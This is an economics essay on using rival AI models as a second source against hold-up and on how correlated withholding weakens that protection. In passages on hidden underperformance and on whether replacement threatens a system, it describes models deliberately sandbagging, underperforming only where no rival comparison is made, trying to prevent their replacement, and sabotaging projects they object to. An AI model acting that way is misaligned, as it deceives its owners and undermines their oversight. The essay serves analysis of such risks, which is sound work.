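# Using rival AI models as a check on an AI system that withholds its work, and the risk that they withhold together

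## Supplier hold-up, second sources and what it means for an AI system to withhold work

Economists call it hold-up when a supplier uses a buyer's dependence to extract better terms. Before signing a contract, the buyer can choose among several suppliers. Afterwards, it depends on the one it chose because it has spent money that is of no use with any other. The classic protection is a second source, another supplier able to deliver the same input.

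The same problem can arise when a firm or government agency gives work to an AI system. The system may refuse the work or deliberately do it badly, or the company that trained it may cut off access. Several companies sell models that do much the same tasks, so a second source seems easy to find. But it would not protect the buyer if the rival models withheld work on the same occasions, whether because of something in their training or because they colluded.

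Throughout, "the owner" means the firm or agency that runs an AI system and has the right to decide how to use it, whether it owns or licenses the model. "The developer" means the company that trained the model.

### How hold-up works

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $5 million a year for a claims-handling system and spends $4 million rebuilding its procedures around it. The system saves the insurer $12 million in the first year. No other supplier's system fits the new procedures, so they are worthless without this one. On the agreed terms, the insurer ends the year $3 million ahead (12 − 5 − 4).

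Once the rebuilding is done, the supplier asks for $10 million. The insurer has already spent the $4 million, so it compares paying $10 million for savings of $12 million with paying nothing and saving nothing. It pays, and ends the year $2 million down. The extra $5 million is only a transfer from one firm to another. Economists worry more that an insurer which expects this will never rebuild its procedures, and then nobody gets the savings.

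The $4 million is a relationship-specific investment. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes the assets behind such an investment as ones that lose productive value if moved to other uses or users. Many bidders may have competed at the outset, but these assets leave a relationship between very few parties, both during the contract and at renewal. Some of the dependence develops only after signing, as people learn by doing. With an AI system, its sources would include the instructions, tests and staff routines that an owner has tuned to one model's behavior.

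A better contract gives the buyer only limited protection. In Williamson's account, all complex contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything. Even a perfectly clear contract can leave the buyer vulnerable to hold-up if the buyer cannot wait for a court to enforce it.

Either a buyer or a supplier can hold up the other, and in the best-known worked example the buyer does it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a press owner who installs a printing press for one publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000. Once the press is in place, the publisher could try to take the remaining $3,000 a day by forcing the price down. But if a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first can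 push the price down only to about that level, and so can take at most $2,000. The second publisher values the press far less than the first does, but its presence still protects a third of the $3,000.

Klein and colleagues also describe the reverse case, which they think may be more realistic. A publisher that can't quickly get another press risks large losses, and the press owner can exploit this by claiming breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs. Such claims are hard to disprove in court. The owner can also threaten to remove the press. Removing it would be illegal, but the threat is credible because even a short gap costs a newspaper a great deal. Faked breakdowns and threatened removal both have close counterparts in AI.

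### What the right to decide gives an owner

If no contract can cover everything, somebody has to decide what it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights of control, which are all the rest. They define ownership of an asset as the purchase of the residual rights. In their simplest case, a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the publisher later wants another print run and the contract has no clause about one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

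*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, the coal's ash content turns out to matter a lot to the plant, but the contract does not mention ash. Because hauling coal from anywhere else is expensive, the mine can supply high-ash coal and charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal. If the plant had bought the mine, it could order low-ash coal and replace a mine manager who disobeyed.

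Property-rights theory does not show that an owner with residual control over an AI system has nothing to fear from it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) reduces the owner's power to the right to exclude others from the asset. This right gives the owner only indirect control over people: workers who need the machine to be productive will act partly in the interest of the person who can shut them out of it. In these models, only people choose how hard to work, and the assets are things like machines and mines that cannot withhold effort.

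An AI system fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is legally something to own or license, like the press, but it does the printer's work. The owner may decide which tasks the system receives, who may use it and when to switch it off, but none of those decisions produces a good answer to a given task. The threat of exclusion works on a worker because the worker wants access later, but the theory doesn't show that a model would respond the same way.

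Hart adds, however, that buying the coal mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for carrying out the order. The plant gains from owning the mine because it can usually find another manager. By the same reasoning, an agency that owned a model outright would have a right to its work but very little power to get it if nothing else could do the model's job.

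*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this branch of economics to AI. Developers train many systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. The paper treats this rule as a contract that is incomplete for similar reasons: designers cannot think of every circumstance, or cannot express what they want in a form the system can learn. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

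They also borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to carry out one's preferred choice, and real authority, the capacity to do so. An owner with an off-switch has formal authority, but to use it well the owner needs to know what the system is doing, and much of that knowledge may have to come from the system itself.

From there Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe something close to hold-up. A powerful system that predicted a rewrite of its reward function might withhold information to keep the old one, and designers might in effect have to compensate it for the change. They call this part of their argument speculative and note a difference from the human case. A human agent already has interests of its own, while an AI system is supposed to have the goal its designer gave it, so a conflict has to come from a gap between the goal as written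 and the goal as meant. They give a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't estimate how often it would occur.

An owner that licenses its model from a developer is in an even weaker position, because the developer keeps many of the residual rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that act through a user's account on someone else's platform. The user is formally the account holder, but the platform controls how the agent may run, and that control may determine what the user's right is worth.

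### Refusal, hidden underperformance and withdrawal

Withholding means not delivering work that one could deliver, so a system that fails at something beyond its ability is not withholding. Three cases fit this definition, and they need different defences.

In an open refusal, the system declines the task and the owner can see that it has declined. This is not necessarily a fault, since an owner may well want a system that refuses to help an employee commit fraud. It becomes a hold-up problem when the owner has a legitimate need for the work and no other way to get it. If the refusal comes from a rule that a developer trained into its models, a second model from the same developer will probably refuse as well, while a competitor's model trained under a different policy might not.

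Hidden underperformance is deliberate poor work that looks like inability. The owner receives a mediocre answer and has no obvious reason to suspect that a better one was available. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that language models had deliberately underperformed in some tests. This case is like the press owner's invented breakdown, except that the developer may know as little about it as the customer does.

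The standard theory also helps least here. The formal models of Grossman and Hart and of Hart and Moore assume that both parties can see what is at issue by the time they renegotiate, as the power plant does when it knows about the ash. But an owner who doesn't know that an AI system is withholding work can't renegotiate over it.

In a withdrawal, the developer cuts off access, narrows the permitted uses or retires the model, though the system itself may still be willing to work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models falls into this category. Withdrawal is the closest of the three cases to ordinary supplier hold-up, because the buyer is dealing with a company that has revenue and a reputation to lose.

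The boundaries are not always clear. A developer could secretly serve a weaker model under the same name, in which case the company, not the system, would be withholding. The distinctions that matter to the owner are who is withholding and whether the owner can see it.

### What a second source has to do

A second source helps the owner in two ways. The owner can move the work to it, which limits what the first supplier can demand. The owner can also give both suppliers the same task and compare the results. A large gap is a reason to ask whether the supplier with the weaker result is holding back.

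A buyer can have a yardstick for its supplier's work without having a replacement supplier, or the reverse. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract for closed car bodies with the manufacturer Fisher Body. As Klein and colleagues describe it, Fisher's price was cost plus 17.6 per cent, and it could not exceed the average market price of similar bodies from other makers. This gave General Motors a yardstick for price, though not for quality. But the same contract bound General Motors to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so the rivals could not serve as replacements. Demand for closed bodies grew fast, General Motors came to think it was overpaying, and by 1926 it had bought Fisher outright. An owner that signs a standby contract with a second AI developer but never sends it any work has a replacement but no second set of results to compare with the first system's.

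The yardstick is imperfect because models differ in real ability. A gap might mean that one system is performing below its ability, or only that the other is better at that kind of task. The comparison gives the owner reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove on its own that a system is withholding work.

For the check to work, four things have to hold:

1. The alternative is capable enough. It need not equal the present system, just as the second publisher did not have to match the first one's $5,500. It has to be good enough that the owner would sooner move than give in.
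2. The switch is quick enough. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A book can wait, and a press anywhere in the country can print it. A newspaper with a broken press tonight gets no help from a press it could hire next month.
3. The owner notices the withholding. A refusal or a cut-off is plain to see, so this condition matters mainly for hidden underperformance.
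4. The alternative does not withhold too.

Klein and colleagues describe how markets deter cheating without courts. A buyer can pay its supplier enough above running costs that losing the future business would hurt the supplier more than cheating would benefit it. This premium has to be larger the longer a violation takes to detect and the more it costs to change suppliers. Such a premium may well restrain a developer, but it is much harder to say whether losing a customer would influence a model.

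Keeping a second source ready also costs money before anything goes wrong. Klein and colleagues count standby facilities among the losses that hold-up causes, because the publisher would not otherwise find them worth having. Hart's power plant could protect itself by locating at an equal distance from several mines, but it would then pay more to transport its coal for as long as it ran. Williamson notes that a buyer can have a product redesigned to depend less on one supplier, at some loss of performance. An owner that keeps its procedures portable between AI models likewise gives up some performance to depend less on any one of them.

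The condition that the alternative does not withhold too gets little attention in the classic examples, because the supplier's commercial interest is enough to meet it. The other mines in Hart's story protect the plant because their owners want to sell coal, whatever the first mine does. A rival AI developer likewise wants the business, but that only settles whether it will offer its model. The model might still underperform on the task, against the wishes of both the developer and the owner. If both models underperformed to a similar degree, the comparison would show no gap, and the owner would most likely conclude that the task was hard.

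## How a second supplier changes the bargain

Suppose an AI system does work worth 100 a month to its owner, costs its supplier almost nothing to run, and has no substitute. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the work stops and neither gets anything. If they are equally patient, the usual prediction is that they split the value equally, 50 each.

Now a rival developer offers a model that does the same job less well. The owner would be left with 80 a month after paying for it. Switching would cost another 10 a month, with the expense of rewriting instructions and retesting spread over the life of the contract. The rival's offer therefore raises the owner's outside option, which is what it can get without the present supplier, from 0 to 70.

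Two views differ on how much the first supplier can still demand. On one view, the rival only caps the demand. The owner could leave and have 70, so it will not accept less, and the supplier gets at most 30. On the other view, the rival is the owner's fallback throughout the talks. The owner has 70 whether or not the two sides agree, so they bargain only over the remaining 30. They split it evenly, which gives the supplier 15 and the owner 85.

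### Which rule applies

Both answers come from a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, which are what each would have without a deal. If the owner's share is x and its disagreement point is 70, the product is (x − 70)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 85. If its disagreement point is 0, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. The owner can get 70 by leaving, so the supplier has to raise its offer from 50 to 70, but no further.

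The choice between 15 and 30 therefore depends on where the disagreement point belongs. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected Nash's formula to a process in which the parties take turns making offers. In one version, the parties want to settle because they lose something by waiting. In the other, they want to settle because the talks might collapse. Each version has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very slight. The disagreement point is what each side receives while the dispute continues in the first version, and what each side would have after a collapse in the second.

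The cap rule assumes that a threat to leave works only if it is believable. Suppose an owner would get 50 by continuing to bargain, and its rival model is worth only 30 after switching costs. The owner can threaten to leave unless the supplier accepts less than 50, but the supplier can ignore the threat because the owner would be worse off leaving. The rival model therefore doesn't affect the price. If the rival model were worth 70, the owner would do better by leaving, so the supplier would have to take the threat seriously. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction against the common practice of treating the outside option as the disagreement point, and the cap rule performed well.

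So an owner that would have to leave its supplier for good should probably count on the cap. But an owner whose software can send each request to either model can run on the rival during a dispute and return when it ends. The rival's value is then what the owner receives during the dispute, so the fallback rule fits better. This owner must pay the 10 a month in advance to keep the second model connected. In return it has 80 during a dispute, so the supplier gets only 10 and the owner keeps 80 after paying for the connection. The owner that would have to leave for good keeps 70.

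The protection shrinks as the rival gets worse or the move gets more expensive:

| Rival's value to the owner | Switching cost | Outside option | Supplier gets (cap) | Supplier gets (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | – | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 95 | 10 | 85 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 80 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 35 |

A one-point drop in the rival's quality hurts the owner as much as a one-point rise in switching costs. Under the cap, the owner loses a full point for either change until the outside option falls to 50, below which the rival no longer helps the owner bargain. Under the fallback rule, the owner loses half a point each time but keeps some protection as long as the rival is worth anything. Switching costs also tend to grow as staff adapt their routines to one model, so an owner's outside option could fall from 70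 to 50 without anyone deciding to change it.

### Why a supplier might invite its own rival

High switching costs also hurt the supplier when it first tries to make a sale. If the insurer described earlier foresees that the supplier will later demand a higher price, it refuses to buy, and the supplier earns nothing. A promise to keep the price low doesn't help much if the supplier can break it.

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show that a monopolist with a new product may gain by committing in advance to let a competitor in. The competitor can arrive late, as long as customers know it will be in the market by the time they have paid their setup costs. Its presence makes a low future price believable. The result holds when setup costs are large. When they are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without the commitment, presumably because an introductory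 discount is enough to win customers.

*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) makes a related argument about quality, which is closer to the problem with AI. Shepard assumes that buyers care about both price and quality, but that a contract can fix only the price. A single supplier can't credibly promise high quality, because it would gain by lowering quality afterwards. If it licenses a competitor, the two have to compete on quality, and buyers who expect this buy more. Licensing can therefore be the most profitable choice even when it raises the industry's costs.

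A seller may want a second source even if its customers fear neither a price rise nor a drop in quality. *Strategic second sourcing in a vertical structure* (Mukherjee, 2004) models a monopolist that sells an input to manufacturers. When it licenses a second producer, the input's price falls by a third. Licensing loses money unless the lower price draws a new manufacturer into the market, in which case demand for the input rises enough to lift the two producers' combined profit about 19 per cent above what the monopolist earned alone.

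In all three models, the second firm sells much the same product as the first. A developer could create similar suppliers by licensing several cloud companies to run its AI model, or by publishing the model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone can run it. This would protect an owner against a price rise and, if the licences were secure, against a cut-off. It wouldn't protect the owner against a refusal or a hidden tendency to underperform, because every host would be running the same model. To guard against those, the owner needs a model trained by a different developer.

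### When a second source does not pay

The case for a second supplier is weaker when the buyer has to pay for it. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, modelled defence procurement as a series of stages and found that a second producer often has limited value and in many cases lowers expected welfare.

One possible reason is that profits also motivate a supplier. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States describe this incentive in fixed-price weapons contracts. A contractor that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the negotiated price falls to match, typically after one to two years. The prospect of these profits also encourages contractors to develop new systems. If a second source competed those profits away, the government would save money on each unit but could end up with a worse system.

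Another drawback is that the buyer must sometimes carry out its threat. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) works out the cheapest contracts for a government whose supplier has private knowledge of its own costs. To get the truth out of the supplier, the government has to stop buying the new system whenever the supplier reports high costs, and turn to an alternative that costs even more. *Managing Supplier Switching* (Demski, Sappington and Spiller, 1987) likewise finds that it can be best to replace a supplier with one known to have higher costs. The buyer accepts the loss so that its supplier has less reason to exaggerate. An AI owner in the same position would have to move work to the model worth 70 while the one worth 100 was still available, and its threat isn't credible if its staff would never accept that.

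Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, weigh the cost of duplicating equipment against the cost of haggling. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the buyer, and the supplier could earn 40 by using its equipment for something else, so the deal creates 60. In their model, bargaining with a lone independent supplier wastes part of this gain. If it wastes a third, 40 is left, and the buyer gets 20 of that. With two independent suppliers ready to do the job, the buyer gets the whole 60. The buyer may therefore gain by subsidising a second supplier if the second set of equipment is cheap enough. When equipment is expensive, at most one supplier is active.

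AI owners are fairly well placed to add a second supplier. Rival developers have already paid to train their models and spread the cost over many customers, so an owner only has to repeat the work of connecting, testing and approving a model. An agency that commissions a model for a specialised purpose is closer to a weapons buyer, since it might have to pay to have a second model built from scratch.

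The reason for keeping two suppliers also affects how to use them. *Using a Dual-Sourcing Option in the Presence of Asymmetric Information* studies buyers whose suppliers know more about their own risk of disruption than the buyers do. Such a buyer can make the suppliers compete to get a better price, or it can diversify by buying from both in case one fails. In the study, the better the buyer's information about the suppliers' reliability, the more it leans towards diversifying.

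### Why close substitutes gain most from bargaining together

The buyer's savings from a second source are the suppliers' losses, so the suppliers have a motive to stop competing. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups decide whether to form one union or two. They form one if they are substitutes in production and two if they are complements.

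In the running example, if the two suppliers bargain separately under the cap rule, the first gets 30 and the rival gets nothing. If they refuse to work except on joint terms, the owner again has no alternative, and together they get 50. They gain 20, the amount the rival's presence had been saving the owner. If the rival were a perfect substitute with no switching cost, competition would drive the first supplier's share to 0, and the two would gain the full 50 by joining forces.

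The owner does worse with two separate suppliers if their models are complements. Suppose each model does half of a job and neither half is any use alone. Either supplier can then block the full value of 100. If the owner and the two suppliers split it equally, the suppliers get about 67 between them, compared with 50 if they bargained as one.

An owner that looks for the strongest backup is therefore also choosing the pair of suppliers with the most to gain from acting together. The suppliers may still be unable to act together, since a joint refusal breaks down if either side does better by defecting. The argument also assumes that the suppliers want something they can share, which could be extra revenue for two developers but is much less obvious for two models.

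### Judging one supplier by another

A second supplier can be informative even if the owner never moves any work to it. The economist Bengt Holmström set out the general argument in 1982. *An Incentive Effect of Multiple Sourcing* (Baiman and Netessine, 2004) summarises it by saying that having more suppliers can improve contracts through relative performance evaluation, also called yardstick comparison, when the same shocks affect all of them.

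Suppose an owner scores a model's work every month. Differences in task difficulty move every model's score by about 10 points from month to month (one standard deviation), and chance moves each model's score separately by about 4 points. One model's score then varies by about 10.8 points, so a 12-point drop could easily be the result of a hard month. If the owner gives the same tasks to a second model and subtracts one score from the other, the difficulty cancels out. The difference varies by only about 5.7 points, so a 12-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

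Comparing the scores can also add more noise than it removes. If difficulty moved scores by only 3 points, one model's score would vary by 5 points, but the difference between the two models' scores would still vary by 5.7. Demski and colleagues rely on the same principle with costs instead of scores. The two suppliers' costs are correlated, so the second supplier's costs provide information about the first's.

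Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 how a regulator could set prices by comparing firms that never compete for the same customers. The regulator pays each firm the average cost of the others. If three hospitals spend $900, $1,000 and $1,100 on a treatment, the first receives $1,050 and keeps $150. If it cuts its cost by another $50, it keeps that too, because its own cost doesn't affect its price. The third hospital receives $950 and loses $150 on each treatment until it becomes more efficient.

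The weakness of both methods is that they remove everything the suppliers have in common. If all three hospitals let their costs rise by $200, the regulator's payments rise by $200. If two models each hold back 12 points' worth of work, the difference between their scores doesn't change.

### Contracts for a client who can leave

Without a second set of results, the client can judge the provider only by the provider's own record. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, October 2026) models this case. A provider receives a series of tasks and can send each one to an expensive model or a cheaper, less accurate one. The client sees only the answers. Because both models sometimes fail, the client can't tell whether a bad answer was due to chance or to the provider deliberately lowering quality. The client can also leave at any point, as customers on subscriptions and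 pay-as-you-go plans usually can.

Several ordinary contracts fail under these conditions. With a flat fee for a fixed period, the provider earns the same whichever model it uses, so the cheaper one is more profitable. Payment per success fails when a client wants one thing done, such as the proof of a theorem, and then leaves. The provider is paid only once, so it will choose the model with the lowest average cost per success. On a coding leaderboard that Velasevic and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time at a cost of 27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 per cent of the time at 8.05. An average success therefore costs about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, in the leaderboard's units.

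When a contract has a fixed length, the cheapest way to make the provider use the better model is to offer a large payment only if every task succeeds. This fails if the client instead leaves after the first bad answer. The contract then always ends with a failure, so the provider never receives the payment and has no reason to use the better model.

This result applies to all-or-nothing pay and doesn't show that leaving quickly is always a mistake. Suppose the client pays a fixed price per attempt and still leaves at the first failure. With the same two models, the client stays for an average of 2.6 attempts if the provider uses the better one and 2 if it uses the cheaper one. The provider then prefers the better model only if the price is above about 94 per attempt, or three and a half times what that model costs to run. Klein, Crawford and Alchian's premium works in the same way, because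 the provider has to earn enough from the client to mind losing it.

Velasevic and colleagues propose a contract that works no matter when the client leaves. It pays the provider a fixed sum if the record of successes and failures by then is at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one. Suppose the better model succeeds 61 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 50 per cent. The provider earns nothing after a single failure, or after one success and then a failure. It earns the full sum after two successes and then a failure, because the better model would produce that record 14.5 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 12.5 per cent. Even if the client leaves at the first failure, the provider is paid 37 per cent of the time with the better model and 25 per cent with the cheaper one, so it has a reason to use the better one. The sum has to be larger when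 the better model costs much more to run or when the two are hard to tell apart.

The rule requires the client to know both success rates. For clients that don't, the paper offers an audit that needs only a promised level of quality and limits the chance of wrongly refusing to pay an honest provider. The paper also assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to insist on such terms, and leaves out rival suppliers and other market forces. Most important for an AI owner, only the client and the provider make choices in the paper's analysis. The AI models turn prompts into answers at a given cost.

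### Whether replacement is a threat to an AI system

Rivals discipline a supplier because each of them wants the business. Developers clearly do, since they lose revenue when a customer leaves, so the theory applies fairly directly when a developer raises its price, secretly serves a weaker model or threatens to cut off access. The main exception would be a developer that cares more about its reason for restricting a customer than about the money.

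It is quite unclear whether the theory applies to the system itself. If training has made a model tend to do poor work on certain tasks, and the model has no preference about whether anyone uses it, the threat of replacement will not change what it does. An owner that notices the problem can still use the rival as a spare and get 70 instead of nothing, which limits the loss to 30 a month.

This also affects which of the two bargaining rules an owner can rely on. In the alternating-offers models, the side that loses less by waiting gets the larger share. A system might lose nothing by waiting, while its owner loses a month's work for each month of delay. The owner can still leave and get 70, so the cap holds even if the system can wait forever. The better result of 85 depends on the system needing a deal as much as the owner does.

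A system that did prefer to stay in use would have a reason to respond to competition. It could do the work properly, but it could also underperform only on tasks that the owner never gives to the second model, or try to prevent its replacement, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. Competition would reward whatever made the system look best in the comparison.

A system might also care about some result in the world and not about whether it is used. Suppose it objects to a project and does bad work to stop it. If the rival model would do the project properly, the bad work achieves nothing, and a system that understood this would have no strategic reason to withhold. If the rival would also do the project badly, the first system loses nothing by being replaced. For such a system, the strength of the threat of replacement depends on how capable the rival is and how far the rival's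 aims differ from its own.

Competition can still influence a system that is indifferent to it, because the developer can retrain the model. But the developer has to notice that it is losing customers, find out why, be able to fix the problem and think the business worth the expense. This is fairly simple when the model refuses openly, because the customer can complain and the developer can change the rule in the next version or keep it. When the model hides its underperformance, the developer may see only that it scores worse than a competitor's model, and can train for higher scores without ever learning that the model was holding back. An owner that has the model's weights could retrain it, but would also have to find out why it was underperforming.

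If developers keep the versions that win customers and drop the ones that lose them, competition might make withholding rarer over several generations of models, even if nobody diagnoses it and no system cares about being chosen. But competition can only correct problems that buyers measure. If a model does poor work only where nobody compares it with a rival, it loses no customers as a result, and its developer has no commercial reason to look for the problem.

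## How correlation reduces the value of a second model

The bargaining examples so far assumed that the rival model would do the work once the owner turned to it. An owner can't count on that if the rival tends to withhold when the first model does. The rival offers less protection the more strongly the two models' withholding is correlated.

### How often both models withhold

Suppose each of two models withholds on a share p of requests. If they do so independently, both withhold on a share p × p, or p². The correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far they depart from independence. It is 0 when one model's withholding gives no information about the other's, and 1 when they always withhold together. Both models then withhold on this share of requests:

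p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model withholds on 10 per cent of requests, both withhold on 1 per cent when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0, 5.5 per cent when it is 0.5, and 10 per cent when it is 1.

At ρ = 0.5, both models withhold on 5.5 per cent of all requests. But the owner turns to the second model only after the first has withheld, so what matters is how often the second also withholds in those cases. Dividing the joint share by p gives this rate as p + ρ(1 − p), which is 55 per cent. The second model therefore does only 45 per cent of the requests that the first has withheld, although it does 90 per cent of requests overall.

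This changes the earlier bargain, in which the rival's work was worth 80 a month and switching cost 10, leaving an outside option of 70. If there is a 55 per cent chance that the rival withholds too, its work is worth 36 on average and the outside option falls to 26, below the threshold of 50 at which it helps the owner under the cap rule. The outside option falls to 50 when the rival withholds in a quarter of the cases in which the first model does, which takes a correlation of only about 0.17.

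Correlation matters even more when withholding is rare. *Effects of Correlated Defaults in Supply Chains* (Babich, Burnetas and Ritchken, 2003) applies the same formula to suppliers that go bankrupt before they deliver. It notes that when such defaults are rare, the chance that the second supplier fails, given that the first has, is roughly ρ. If two models each withhold once in 1,000 requests, and do so independently, both will withhold on the same request about once in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about once in 10,000.

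The two models may withhold at different rates. If the first withholds on 10 per cent of requests and the second on only 2 per cent, the second will also withhold on at most a fifth of the requests where the first does. A rival that seldom withholds is therefore a fairly good backup, even if it withholds only when the first model does.

### Why separately built models can still withhold together

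Models may not be independent even if separate companies build them without any contact. Software engineers once hoped that working separately would keep teams from making the same mistakes. They had several teams write the same program, ran all the versions at once and took a majority vote, so that the other versions would correct any one team's mistake.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work is not enough. Their model starts from the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on a given input. Later writers call this share the input's difficulty. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so if the difficulty is 0.6, both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6. But inputs differ in difficulty, and the user doesn't know which will come next. The chance that both programs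 fail on the next input is therefore the average of the squared difficulties, and this works out as:

p² + the variance of difficulty across inputs

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under the other 60 per cent. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time, not 25. The only link between the coins is that they are tossed under the same conditions.

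The same reasoning applies to requests, if a "hard" request means one that models tend to withhold on, even if it takes little skill. Suppose 60 per cent of models would withhold on each of the hardest tenth of requests, and no model would withhold on the rest. A model picked at random would withhold on 6 per cent of requests. If withholding were uncorrelated between models, two models would both withhold on 0.36 per cent of requests. Instead, both withhold on 36 per cent of the hard tenth, which is 3.6 per cent of all requests, or ten times as many. Once the first model withholds, the owner knows the request is hard, so the chance that the second will withhold rises from 6 to 60 per cent. In the earlier formula, ρ is about 0.57.

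The gap can be wider when inputs vary more in difficulty. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs whose difficulty runs from 0 to 0.7. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs both fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times what independence predicts. The paper also notes that difficulty depends on how the teams work, so a different development process would make different inputs hard. Similarly, models trained another way might do work that most of today's models withhold.

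These results describe an average pair of programs. A particular pair might never fail on the same input, as Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge, or might always fail together, so an owner has to measure how often its own pair does. It has good reason to expect some overlap. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently in an experiment with human programmers, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) rejected it again with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

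Measuring joint withholding takes many requests if it is rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the owner would need about 4,600 requests, with at least one model doing the work on each, to be as confident that two models withhold together no more than once in 1,000. The requests would have to resemble real use, and the owner would have to be able to recognise withholding.

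### Choosing models that differ by design

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) drop this assumption. In their model, a manager has the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both programs fail is then the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware.

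Suppose a second developer trains its models under different rules, so that a different tenth of requests is hard for them. If the two tenths don't overlap, the owner always has one model that will do the work. If they overlap only by chance, they share 1 per cent of requests, and both models withhold on 0.36 per cent, as independence predicts. If half of each tenth is shared, both withhold on 1.8 per cent. The second developer's different rules therefore help even when many of the hard requests are shared, but joint withholding is rarer than independence predicts only if the overlap is smaller than chance would produce.

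Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A negative covariance would also help little. If two models each withhold 10 per cent of the time and do so independently, they withhold together 1 per cent of the time, so even models that never withheld together would improve on independence by only one percentage point. Full positive correlation would raise the joint rate by nine points, to 10 per cent.

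The owner needs a second model that works where the first doesn't, and its other weaknesses matter less. A model can be very different from the first and still not meet this need. Suppose such a model withholds on many requests that the first handles well, but also on 70 per cent of those that are hard for the first. The two would withhold together on 4.2 per cent of requests, compared with 3.6 per cent if the second model were of the same kind as the first.

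An owner running several models can also spread them across developers. Littlewood and Miller prove that if a system needs only one working version and all else is equal, it is best to use every available method as evenly as possible. With five models from three developers, that means using two models from each of two developers and one from the third. They found no simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to work, and Littlewood and colleagues note that diversity can make those systems worse.

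### Why adding more models may not help

If 10 per cent of requests are hard and 60 per cent of models withhold on each hard request, every additional model reduces joint withholding by 40 per cent. Five models would all withhold on about 0.8 per cent of requests. That rate is far higher than it would be if the models withheld independently, but it keeps falling as models are added.

A common cause is different because it makes every model withhold at once. A government order that bound all developers would be one example, and the failure of a cloud service that hosted all their models would be another. Suppose a common cause strikes with probability c, and otherwise each of n models withholds independently with probability q. The chance that they all withhold is:

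c + (1 − c)qⁿ

As the owner adds models, qⁿ shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. The table compares this case with the other two. In the common-cause column, c is 2 per cent and each model withholds 10 per cent of the time overall.

| Number of models | All withhold: independent, 10% each | All withhold: common cause, 10% each | All withhold: hard requests, 6% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
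| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 2.16% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 0.78% |

When a common cause can make all the models withhold their work, the second model is very useful, the third helps a little and the rest add almost nothing. An owner that wants to reduce the risk of them all withholding together to below 2 per cent has to remove that cause or find a supplier whose models it doesn't affect.

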